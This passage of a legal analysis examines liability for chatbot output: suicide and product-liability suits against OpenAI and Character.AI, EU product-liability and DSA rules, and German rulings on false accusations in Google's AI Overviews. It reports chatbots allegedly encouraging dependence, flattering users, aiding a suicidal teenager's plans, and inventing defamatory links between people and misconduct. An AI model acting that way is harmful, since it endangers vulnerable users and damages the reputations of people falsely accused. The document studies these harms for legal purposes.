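*Walters* points the other way. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made false statements, since it had warned users about them and worked to reduce them. Cason treated that work as evidence against actual malice, and she did not think general knowledge of errors was enough to show negligence either. In a post, Goldman reads the opinion as implying that taking steps to reduce hallucination always rules out actual malice. That seems too strong for a developer that reduces errors in general but ignores a letter about one of them,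 which is roughly what Starbuck alleges.

Ignorance is also a weaker defense once someone has complained. If a developer closed its complaints address, people could still write to its legal department or tag its executives on X, as Starbuck did. A court could treat a refusal to read complaints as deliberate avoidance of the truth. Against private claimants, ignorance may hurt the developer more than it helps, because a reasonable publisher would probably have tested its product.

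The advice is stronger for errors that only the developer has found. If its staff test the model on 10,000 named people and find 40 false accusations, the company then knows of 40 specific falsehoods, some of them about public figures who could not otherwise have proved actual malice. The test report is good evidence of care if the company blocks the accusations promptly, but it could help those public figures prove malice if the company has no reliable way to block them or releases the model first. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the company to record only the overall error rate and discard the names, but its engineers need the names to block the accusations.

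## Defective-design and negligence claims over chatbot conversations

A parent whose child has died after months of talking to a chatbot often can't point to a single reply that was libellous or even plainly wrong. Several such parents have instead sued over the chatbot as a defective product, claiming that the company designed it dangerously, tested it too little or failed to warn of its risks. These claims avoid the choice between conduit and speaker because liability depends on what the company built or how much care it took.

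### What a claimant has to prove, and how a chat log helps

American courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and considers whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, allows claimants to use either test. If they use the risk-utility test and show that the design caused the injury, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

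Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. According to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Habib alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. He also alleges that when Mathias asked in late March whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that on April 22 it agreed to help Mathias schedule posts to appear after his death.

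A jury could apply the consumer-expectation test to the last of these exchanges without much help, since most people would expect a chatbot to recognise what the request meant. But most people probably have no settled expectation about how early it should notice danger in a conversation about the Stoics. The risk-utility test works better for that question, and chat logs are unusually good evidence for it. An expert could feed Mathias's messages into a version of the chatbot with stronger safeguards, repeat this many times because the replies vary, and count how often it recognised the danger. The experiment is flawed, though, because a different reply in March would have changed what Mathias wrote next.

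A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the company knew or should have known about but users did not. The claimant must also show that a warning would have made a difference, which a conversation log can rarely prove. Habib says his son "wouldn't have touched it" if he had known of a risk, and that the family never worried about the technology. The usual notice that answers may contain mistakes helped OpenAI against Mark Walters, but it would not have told the family about this danger.

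Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. It concerns the company's conduct, so a claimant can win even if the court decides that a chatbot is not a product. Some claimants add negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as the breach. Four of the eight cases described in one court filing rely on it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A chat log can show what the user had told the system before each reply, but claimants need the company's own records to show whether staff knew that the system handled such messages badly.

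Causation is likely to be the hardest element to prove. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, with exceptions where the defendant could foresee it or had a special duty to prevent it. A chat log full of explicit warnings helps show that the death was foreseeable. But the same log may also record an earlier illness, trouble at school, or repeated advice to call a crisis line, which the defence will use to dispute causation.

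The link is even weaker when the user harms someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued because OpenAI did not notify police about the alleged shooter, and that people who were present filed thirty more complaints in September. The claim about the police is that OpenAI failed to act on a conversation, so a refusal by the chatbot would not have answered the claim.

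### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to "Dany", a character based on *Game of Thrones*. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, he allegedly fell in love with the character, and in 2024 he killed himself seconds after it told him to "come home" as soon as possible. A filter looking for dangerous words would have passed that message, because it is alarming only in light of what he had written before.

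His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024) pleaded strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots designed to seem human and keep children engaged had manipulated and sexually groomed her son.

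On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). In deciding what counted as a product, she separated the app from what its characters said. Garcia could sue over the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over "ideas or expressions" within it.

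Commentators disagree about how much the judge decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* describes her as finding that the app is a product when the defect lies in its design. A legal essay, *The Listener's First Amendment*, describes her as treating the app as a product for the purposes of the motion without holding that it is one. The difference matters less because a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't bind other courts, though the ruling did give later claimants a way to plead their cases.

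Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. But she declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The company could still raise the constitutional defence later in the case.

Character Technologies tried unsuccessfully to take the question to an appeals court before trial. On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. The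 case therefore ended without a jury deciding whether the design was defective or an appeals court reviewing what Conway had said about speech.

### Do design claims punish words by another name?

FIRE, a free-speech group, thinks the ruling was wrong. In its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Parents have sued over song lyrics, films and role-playing games after a child's suicide or violence, and they have generally lost. If a lawyer can get around the First Amendment by calling a novel's plot a "design", novels have little protection. FIRE filed its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) when Character Technologies tried to appeal early.

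Garcia's side replied that nobody was speaking. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because the model generates text by statistical methods. Garcia cited a case about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk. A federal appeals court refused to hear a claim about Blackie's own free speech because he was not a person, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

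The comparison with the cat is of limited help because readers have a right to receive information. A user who asks a chatbot about abortion law or a government scandal has an interest in the answer, regardless of who or what composed it. If output were never speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Conway's willingness to consider users' rights is a better starting point, and it leaves room for the narrower argument that some design claims don't depend on what the chatbot said.

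One way to tell whether a claim targets a chatbot's design or its speech is to ask whether the feature at issue would be the same if the words were different. An app that never checks ages, or lets a child talk until four in the morning without a break, has the same feature whether the conversation is about suicide or football. A court can require age checks or breaks without choosing which ideas people may read. Flattery and declarations of love are harder to separate from speech. A chatbot can become less flattering only by saying different things, so a jury that finds flattery defective is judging words, even if it judges them as a pattern across thousands of replies.

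Older cases suggest another distinction, between expression and technical instruments. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be too. A philosophical conversation with a chatbot resembles the book, while a suit filed in October 2026 looks more like a case about a chart. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive.

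### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases in San Francisco

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, became his "confidant and therapist", and that its memory of past conversations and its manner encouraged him to rely on it. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, and that its monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened.

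Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the parents' allegation that OpenAI already had technology to stop a conversation and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but not for talk of self-harm. This comparison could help them under the risk-utility test because it is evidence that a safer design was feasible. It isn't conclusive, since software can recognise a request for song lyrics more easily than despair, and a user who is refused lyrics loses very little.

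In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had misused ChatGPT and broken terms that forbid minors to use it without a parent's consent, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also pleaded Section 230. The argument about terms seems weak, because a designer has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of service. The referrals are better evidence of care, but the family can answer that ChatGPT continued the conversations even though it had repeatedly detected the danger.

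The case has not reached trial. In February 2026 a California court combined it with eleven others for pretrial purposes as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Raines had opposed this, as San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four co-lead counsel and a six-member committee to lead for the claimants (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 he had 33 suits before him, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

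OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. This position has some support: a California judge held in *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) that Facebook was more like a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The federal judge handling the social media addiction cases instead compared each feature with a physical product, so a faulty parental control could be a product even if the whole platform was not. That approach matches Conway's and fits chatbots well. Even if Schulman sides with OpenAI on this question, the negligence claims should survive.

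Other courts may rule first. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* while the state cases went on. The suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the judge found too little overlap between *Lyons* and the state cases. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. On October 14 eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main accusation as false assurances of safety, especially to parents. A state that can prove a deceptive claim about safety may not need to prove that the product was defective or caused any particular death.

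### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled much of what Schulman has to decide. Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release.

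The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for professional purposes, and loss of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes at all. It does not cover damage to reputation, so the magazine publisher could not claim under it, and neither could a user who was upset but had no medically recognised harm.

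Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

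An explanatory recital in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes "information", such as the content of media files and e-books, from the meaning of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 2021, when it held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The exclusion could matter a great deal for chatbots, because a developer could argue that a dangerous reply is only information. A claimant would answer that the defect is in the software that generated the reply, as it would be if a navigation system sent a driver the wrong way down a motorway. The claimant's argument looks stronger to me, but no court has decided the question.

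Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Assistants released before then stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them, and a major update can count as a new product. Developers replace their models every few months, so the old rules will not protect them for long. The directive also bars companies from excluding their liability by contract, including through terms of service.

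### What a claim about a whole conversation rewards

Suppose a successful claim over a death costs the developer $10 million and one death in ten leads to such a claim. Each death then costs the developer $1 million on average. With the same 5 cents at stake in each answer, under the refusal formula the developer should refuse any message with more than a 1 in 20 million chance of contributing to a death. No model can estimate the risk of a single message that precisely. Nearly everyone who asks "How did Seneca die?" is doing homework, and when the question is worrying, it is because of something the user wrote an hour or a month earlier.

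A developer gains more from monitoring the conversation than from refusing particular questions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 1,500 in every million users would be in danger. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people in danger and 9,985 who are not, such as novelists and nurses. About seven in eight flagged users would be fine. Cutting off everyone flagged would therefore do a lot of harm, but replying more carefully and mentioning a crisis line does almost none when the alarm is false. Calling the police or a parent makes sense only with much higher confidence that the user is in danger.

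Age estimation helps for similar reasons, since it identifies users who need a more cautious setting. But it is a limited response to these suits, because three of the five people whose deaths featured in the filing that The Volokh Conspiracy describes were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

Less flattering chatbots could protect users of any age. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). A developer facing such claims has reason to measure flattery before release and to delay a model that flatters too much, even if users like it.

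Testing records become important evidence for both sides. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects claimants to seek safety evaluations, internal messages and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These records help a developer that fixed the fault and hurt one that didn't, as with tests for false accusations about named people. A European developer without such records would have little evidence to rebut a presumption of defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) warns that defendants may have to disclose extensive information about design decisions before they win on legal grounds.

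These claims also create some less welcome incentives. A company that expects to cite its number of crisis-line referrals in court has reason to include one in every reply to a gloomy message, whether or not users still read them. It may also prefer to keep logs for less time. The claims over Tumbler Ridge give companies a reason to report users to the police, which could discourage people from confiding thoughts they would never act on. Courts can order a narrower remedy when they know who the dangerous user is. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

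### What the companies changed after the suits

Both companies have since made changes of the kind that these incentives would predict.

| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announces changes to its models for minors and a notice after an hour of use | Garcia sues the same day |
| December 12, 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Texas families had sued days earlier |
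| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI describes how ChatGPT handles distress and promises improvements | The Raines sue the same day |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and Garcia and Adam's father had testified in the Senate |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's main model to recognise distress better | California passes a law on companion chatbots |
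| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI's deadline for ending open-ended chat for under-18s | Senators had proposed a ban in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction | More families had sued in November |

The dates fit the idea that lawsuits cause safety changes only slightly better than they fit other explanations. Character.AI announced its new model for teenagers three days after the Texas families sued, so it must have begun that work before the suit, though the suit may have affected when it made the announcement. By the autumn of 2025, regulators, legislators and journalists were all pressing for much the same measures. When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators.

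In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because users found the model absurdly flattering. Concern for its reputation was enough, without a suit of this kind, as Spier and Van Loo would expect when the people affected are customers who can see the fault. A teenager who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may not see it, and his parents may see nothing, so liability probably adds more to the company's incentive to fix the fault in such cases.

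### When a refusal could do harm

In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard to keep users engaged. They say the company's earlier guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with instructions to keep listening and not to "change or quit the conversation".

When someone finally admits to suicidal thoughts, a reply that takes them seriously and asks whether anyone is nearby could be safer than a stock refusal. A refusal may lead them to conclude that nobody wants to hear about it, or to turn to a chatbot with no safeguards. But this argument supports a short conversation that leads the person to human help much better than it supports months of dependence. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which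 is when they matter most under the policy of staying in the conversation.

The two aims are compatible up to a point. A model can refuse to give information about methods but keep talking and encourage the user to contact a relative or a crisis line. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is cruder. It removes the danger of harmful conversations, but also whatever comfort some teenagers got from chatting. The company phased out access over several weeks instead of ending it overnight.

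The risk-utility test can, in principle, account for the harm that refusals do, because a jury must consider what the safer alternative would have made worse. But there will be less evidence of that harm than of the harm from continued conversations. The family of a user who dies after a chatbot keeps talking has a long log to show the jury. If the chatbot instead ends the conversation and the user dies a week later, the log stops at a refusal and a telephone number, and the family may never think of suing.

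## The EU hosting exemption and search answers written by AI

The Munich publishers sued over harm to their reputation under ordinary German civil law, because the EU's new product liability rules do not cover such harm. Google replied that it runs a search engine and should be liable only as an intermediary. The Digital Services Act (DSA) determines how far EU law supports that reply. This 2022 regulation took over three liability exemptions, nearly unchanged, from a directive of 2000.

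### What the DSA exempts

Each exemption covers information that users of a service provide, and each has its own conditions.

| Article | Service | Example | Exempt as long as it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mere conduit | Internet access provider | does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change what it contains |
| 5 | Caching | Network that keeps temporary copies of web pages close to readers | leaves the information unchanged, meets some technical conditions, and removes a copy quickly on learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
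| 6 | Hosting | Social network | does not know of the illegal content, or acts quickly once it does |

The hosting exemption is a form of notice-based liability. In a claim for damages, the host also loses the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Under Article 16, a complaint gives the host this knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Kenneth Zeran's complaints to AOL did not affect its immunity under Section 230, but they would probably have ended its exemption in the EU.

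Article 8 forbids member states from making these services monitor everything they transmit or store, or actively search for illegal activity. Courts may still order a host to keep a particular statement off its service. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that such an order can extend to reworded versions, provided the host can recognise them without making its own legal assessment. Under Article 7, a service does not lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith, so Prodigy's screening would not have counted against it.

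The exemptions can only remove liability that national law has created. Even an exempt host can face an injunction, because Article 6(4) lets courts order it to end or prevent an infringement. In June 2026 Landgericht Köln (2026), Cologne's regional court, ordered a Dublin company to stop showing certain advertisements beside searches for a cat medicine. The court described the service as a host whose customers write their own advertisements and choose the search terms that trigger them.

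### When a host becomes too active

The Court of Justice extends the hosting exemption to only some of the companies that store users' material. In *Google France* (2010), trade mark owners objected to advertisers buying their brand names as search keywords. The Court held that Google could be a host for the advertisements unless it had played an active role that gave it knowledge or control of what it stored. Taking payment and matching keywords to searches did not make its role active. The Court told the national judges to consider whether Google had helped to write the advertisements or choose the keywords.

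In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court found that a marketplace plays an active role if it helps sellers promote their offers or improve how they present them. Ten years later, in a case about YouTube, it held that automatically indexing videos and recommending them to viewers was not enough. The platform had to know about specific illegal content.

None of these cases concerned generated text, but the test of who wrote the advertisement weighs against Google, because its software writes the whole overview. That test resembles the American material contribution test, under which Roommates.com lost Section 230 protection for its own questions but kept it for its users' comments. Google's best reply is that the model writes automatically and nobody at the company knows what it has written. That reply addresses only knowledge, and a service can also lose the exemption by having control over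 the content. Google chooses the model, its instructions and the pages it may use, though not the wording of each overview.

A simpler objection is that the exemptions cover information from users, and an explanatory recital in the DSA excludes information that comes from the service itself. If the overview is Google's own information, a court does not need to ask how active a host Google was.

### Where a search engine fits

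The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, and an intermediary service as a conduit, a cache or a host. A search engine should therefore be one of the three, but the DSA doesn't specify which. Hosting is an awkward fit because Google's software finds and copies web pages, normally without the website owners asking Google to store them. Caching describes the copying better, but a search index is used to find and rank pages, not to deliver them faster as a cache does.

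The choice affects when the search engine has to act. A host must respond to a sound complaint about an illegal page. A caching provider can wait until the page disappears at its source or an authority orders its removal, so the victim would have to pursue the website first.

The DSA's definition of a search engine covers results "in any format", which could include a written summary. But the definition applies to the service as a whole, and a search engine can still write some of the text it displays. ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine likewise imposes duties on its provider but does not make its answers someone else's information.

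### The Munich overviews

The case concerned two connected publishing companies. On January 20, 2026, someone searched for the name of their online shop together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Google's AI Overview described the shop as a scam, listed supposed signs of it, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a different text, with the accusation that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

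In both overviews, the model had joined two sets of facts, citing a law firm's warning about another business. LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court that heard the case, found that the warning did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not deal with complaints at that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On February 10 a search still returned much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a note not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This correction was better than a refusal because it cleared the publisher and kept the warning about the other firm.

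### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law allows an injunction against a *Störer*, someone who interferes with another person's rights, even if they are not at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm itself. An indirect interferer contributes to harm that someone else causes, and has narrower duties. A search engine becomes a direct interferer if it makes other people's content its own. The test is whether a reasonable user would think the search engine had taken responsibility for the content. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has told judges to be cautious about concluding that it has.

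LG München I attributed the AI overviews to Google partly because of how they were written. They first affirmed the accusation, then arranged the material under headings found in none of the sources and added advice. The court also relied on the fact that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court put the most weight on claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the publishers' connection with the other business. This is the most convincing part of the judgment, because only Google could have been the source of a connection that no website had made. A court that relied on style alone would have to treat nearly every summary as the search engine's own, since even a faithful summary uses new words and headings.

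Google pointed to two precedents. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice had held that a search engine need not check the pages it lists, and has to act only when someone notifies it of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich court thought neither reason applied to an overview, because Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, and people can still find things through the ordinary links without the summary.

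Google's other precedent, a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, was closer to this case. The Federal Court of Justice had accepted that search suggestions were Google's own content, but required Google to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich judges replied that an overview gives an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question. Readers do learn more from an answer, but that doesn't explain why Google's liability should depend on a complaint for suggestions and not for overviews.

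The judges seem to have noticed the difficulty. They said a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but left the point open because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. Vetrugno correctly classifies the ruling as direct liability, but it is less clear that Google would have lost if it had corrected the overview within a day of the first letter.

### Source links and the hurried reader

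Google also argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. OpenAI had won with a similar argument in *Walters*, where the only reader had good reasons to doubt the answer. The Munich court asked how a typical reader would understand the overview.

The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline. German courts hold a newspaper liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview also made sense by itself, and the court found nothing in its text to suggest that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if readers had to check every link behind it.

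The last point answers general warnings well, since Google offers the overview to save people reading. It is less persuasive against a precise warning. If the overview had noted that the law firm's article was about another company, a hurried reader would have seen the correction along with the accusation.

### The duty to check, and whether it is workable

Google said the publishers' complaints had not revealed an obvious violation. It had no way of knowing whether the publishers were connected with the other business, and customer reviews contained real grievances about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. Under the 2018 precedent, this argument might have been enough.

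The court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google did not need to investigate the publishers' corporate structure, because opening the cited article would have shown that it was about someone else. The judges also worried that the publishers might have no remedy if Google had to act only on obvious violations, because they could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusation. Volokh makes the same objection to immunity in the United States.

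At the hearing, Google argued that such liability would make it impossible to use AI in search. The court answered that Google had neither explained nor substantiated this, and that search works without the overviews. The court was right on the evidence, since Google had produced an improved overview within weeks. But the court's answer covers only complaints about particular summaries. If Google had to compare every sentence with its sources before showing it, the cost would depend on how many overviews it produces, and the judgment contains no estimate of that.

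The court's answer also depends on having sources to compare. An assistant that replies from its weights alone has no list of pages that a sentence is based on, so its developer would have to search for evidence afterwards or leave the accusation out.

The court had classed Google as a direct interferer, so it held that Google could not use the hosting exemption in Article 6. It did so in one paragraph, without working through the active-role cases. The exemption may not have affected the result, because the publishers wanted an injunction, which Article 6(4) permits even against a host. The exemption would matter much more in a claim for damages for the weeks before a complaint.

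### An accurate summary can still be unlawful

Several of the banned accusations had some basis in online reviews, such as the claims that the publishers were unreachable by phone and demanded money from customers who had already paid. But German law requires whoever states a damaging fact to prove it, and LG München I held that reviews by unknown people could not serve as proof. Google couldn't blame the reviewers, because it had put their complaints into its own words.

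So a program that only checks whether a source supports each claim would not have fully protected Google. The source also has to be good enough to show the claim is true, or the assistant has to make clear it is reporting a customer's complaint. Even then, a German court might find that Google had spread the accusation, since the injunction covers spreading a claim as well as asserting it.

The publishers won only part of their case. The court let stand a statement that they worked with a debt collector, because it did not damage their reputation enough to shift the burden of proof and they had not disproved it. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

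The court treated the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law usually protects. It gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google held it. American courts might see this differently, since Judge Conway was willing to consider Character.AI users' right to receive speech. The Munich judges weighed Google's interest in expressing itself but not, in that passage, users' interest in reading a critical answer.

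### The Berlin perfume case

Four days later LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled in Google's favour. A perfume distributor had objected to answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, a version of Google search in which users can ask follow-up questions. When asked for a "scent twin" of a named brand, meaning a cheap perfume that imitates a famous one, Google's AI listed suppliers of imitations and linked to their websites. The distributor said this infringed trade marks it was entitled to enforce.

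A trade mark owner can object only if the defendant itself uses the mark in trade. Under the Court of Justice's decisions, the defendant must engage in active conduct, control the use, and make the mark part of its own commercial communication. A marketplace that merely lets sellers display a brand does not use it. But Amazon may be using the mark if shoppers could believe that Amazon itself is selling another trader's goods, for instance because it presents all offers in the same way under its own logo.

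The Berlin judges found that Google was not using the perfume brands, because it sells no perfume and a reasonably attentive user would understand that the AI was summarising other people's websites. The links, previews and position of the overview above the search results supported this. Advertisements for imitations sometimes appeared directly above the overview, but the court thought they made no difference, because *Google France* had held that being paid for advertising does not amount to using the advertiser's keyword.

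The court also found that Google did not control the content. The AI's answer depended on which published information best matched the question, and the distributor offered no evidence that Google favoured its advertising customers. The distributor's unfair competition claim failed too. The two companies did not compete, and the court regarded any extra sales of imitations as a side effect of answering the question.

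### How far the courts disagree

The results are compatible because the Munich court had to decide who was responsible for false accusations, while the Berlin court had to decide whether Google was promoting goods under someone else's brand. A newspaper that compares a famous perfume with a cheap copy doesn't normally use the trade mark to sell perfume, but it is responsible for every sentence in the article. A failure to act after notice had also been important in Munich, but the Berlin distributor made clear that this was not its complaint.

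SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rulings, concludes that they need not contradict each other. On its reading, an answer becomes the provider's own as it makes more judgments and departs further from its sources. The Munich overview gave advice and invented connections, while the Berlin lists largely matched the search results.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile on their facts than in their reasoning. According to the Munich judges, only Google could influence the algorithms behind the overview, whereas the Berlin judges found that Google had no decisive influence on what it contained. They also disagreed about what readers expect. The Berlin court thought that users do not expect Google to create its own content, even if the AI does not expressly refer to its sources. That view would make it harder to hold Google responsible for the scam answer. However,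 the Berlin court assumed that the AI was summarising what the websites contained, so it did not have to decide what happens when the summary contains something that they do not.

Both courts were partly right about control. Google does not pick the brands in an answer about perfume, but it can add a step that checks an accusation against its source, and it can remove an overview. Control over individual words seems the wrong test for a system that writes billions of them. A court could instead ask whether the company could have prevented the kind of error that occurred, which is close to what Spier and Van Loo recommend for platforms.

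Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary from another law firm, favours the Berlin approach. It warns that treating every generated response as the provider's statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. It also cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which focuses on labelling and transparency and does not treat all output as authored by the provider. The warning about moderation is reasonable, but the argument from the code is weaker because such a code does not need to settle who is liable for a false accusation.

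### Other rulings in Germany

In 2024, before AI Overviews came to Germany, a court in Kiel reached a result like Munich's. An automated business directory had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets, because software had matched a notice to the wrong firm. The court held the directory's operator liable as a direct interferer, even though no employee had looked at the entry.

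In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order over Grok's false statement on X that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money. Vetrugno lists the order among cases that apply personality rights to generated text. A court can more easily treat Grok's replies as the operator's statements than it can a search summary surrounded by links, because Grok posts them in public under its own account. The order gives less guidance on private conversations.

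Vetrugno also cites a Frankfurt ruling from the same month. The court accepted in principle that a false overview could break competition law, but the doctors' association that sued lost. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law. Vetrugno sees all these decisions as converging on one position, but he leaves out the Berlin ruling, which fits less easily.

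The closest successor to the Munich case came from Aachen on September 24, 2026. A doctor had left his post as a professor and head physician at a university hospital that summer. In late August, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode produced in response to a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the AI reported that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and collected a six-figure settlement. These claims apparently concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles linked as sources did not name the doctor.

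He complained to Google the same day, and Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the Aachen court followed Munich and banned three versions of the text. It, too, relied partly on Google's knowledge of the error, so it did not have to decide whether Google would be liable for an error that nobody had reported.

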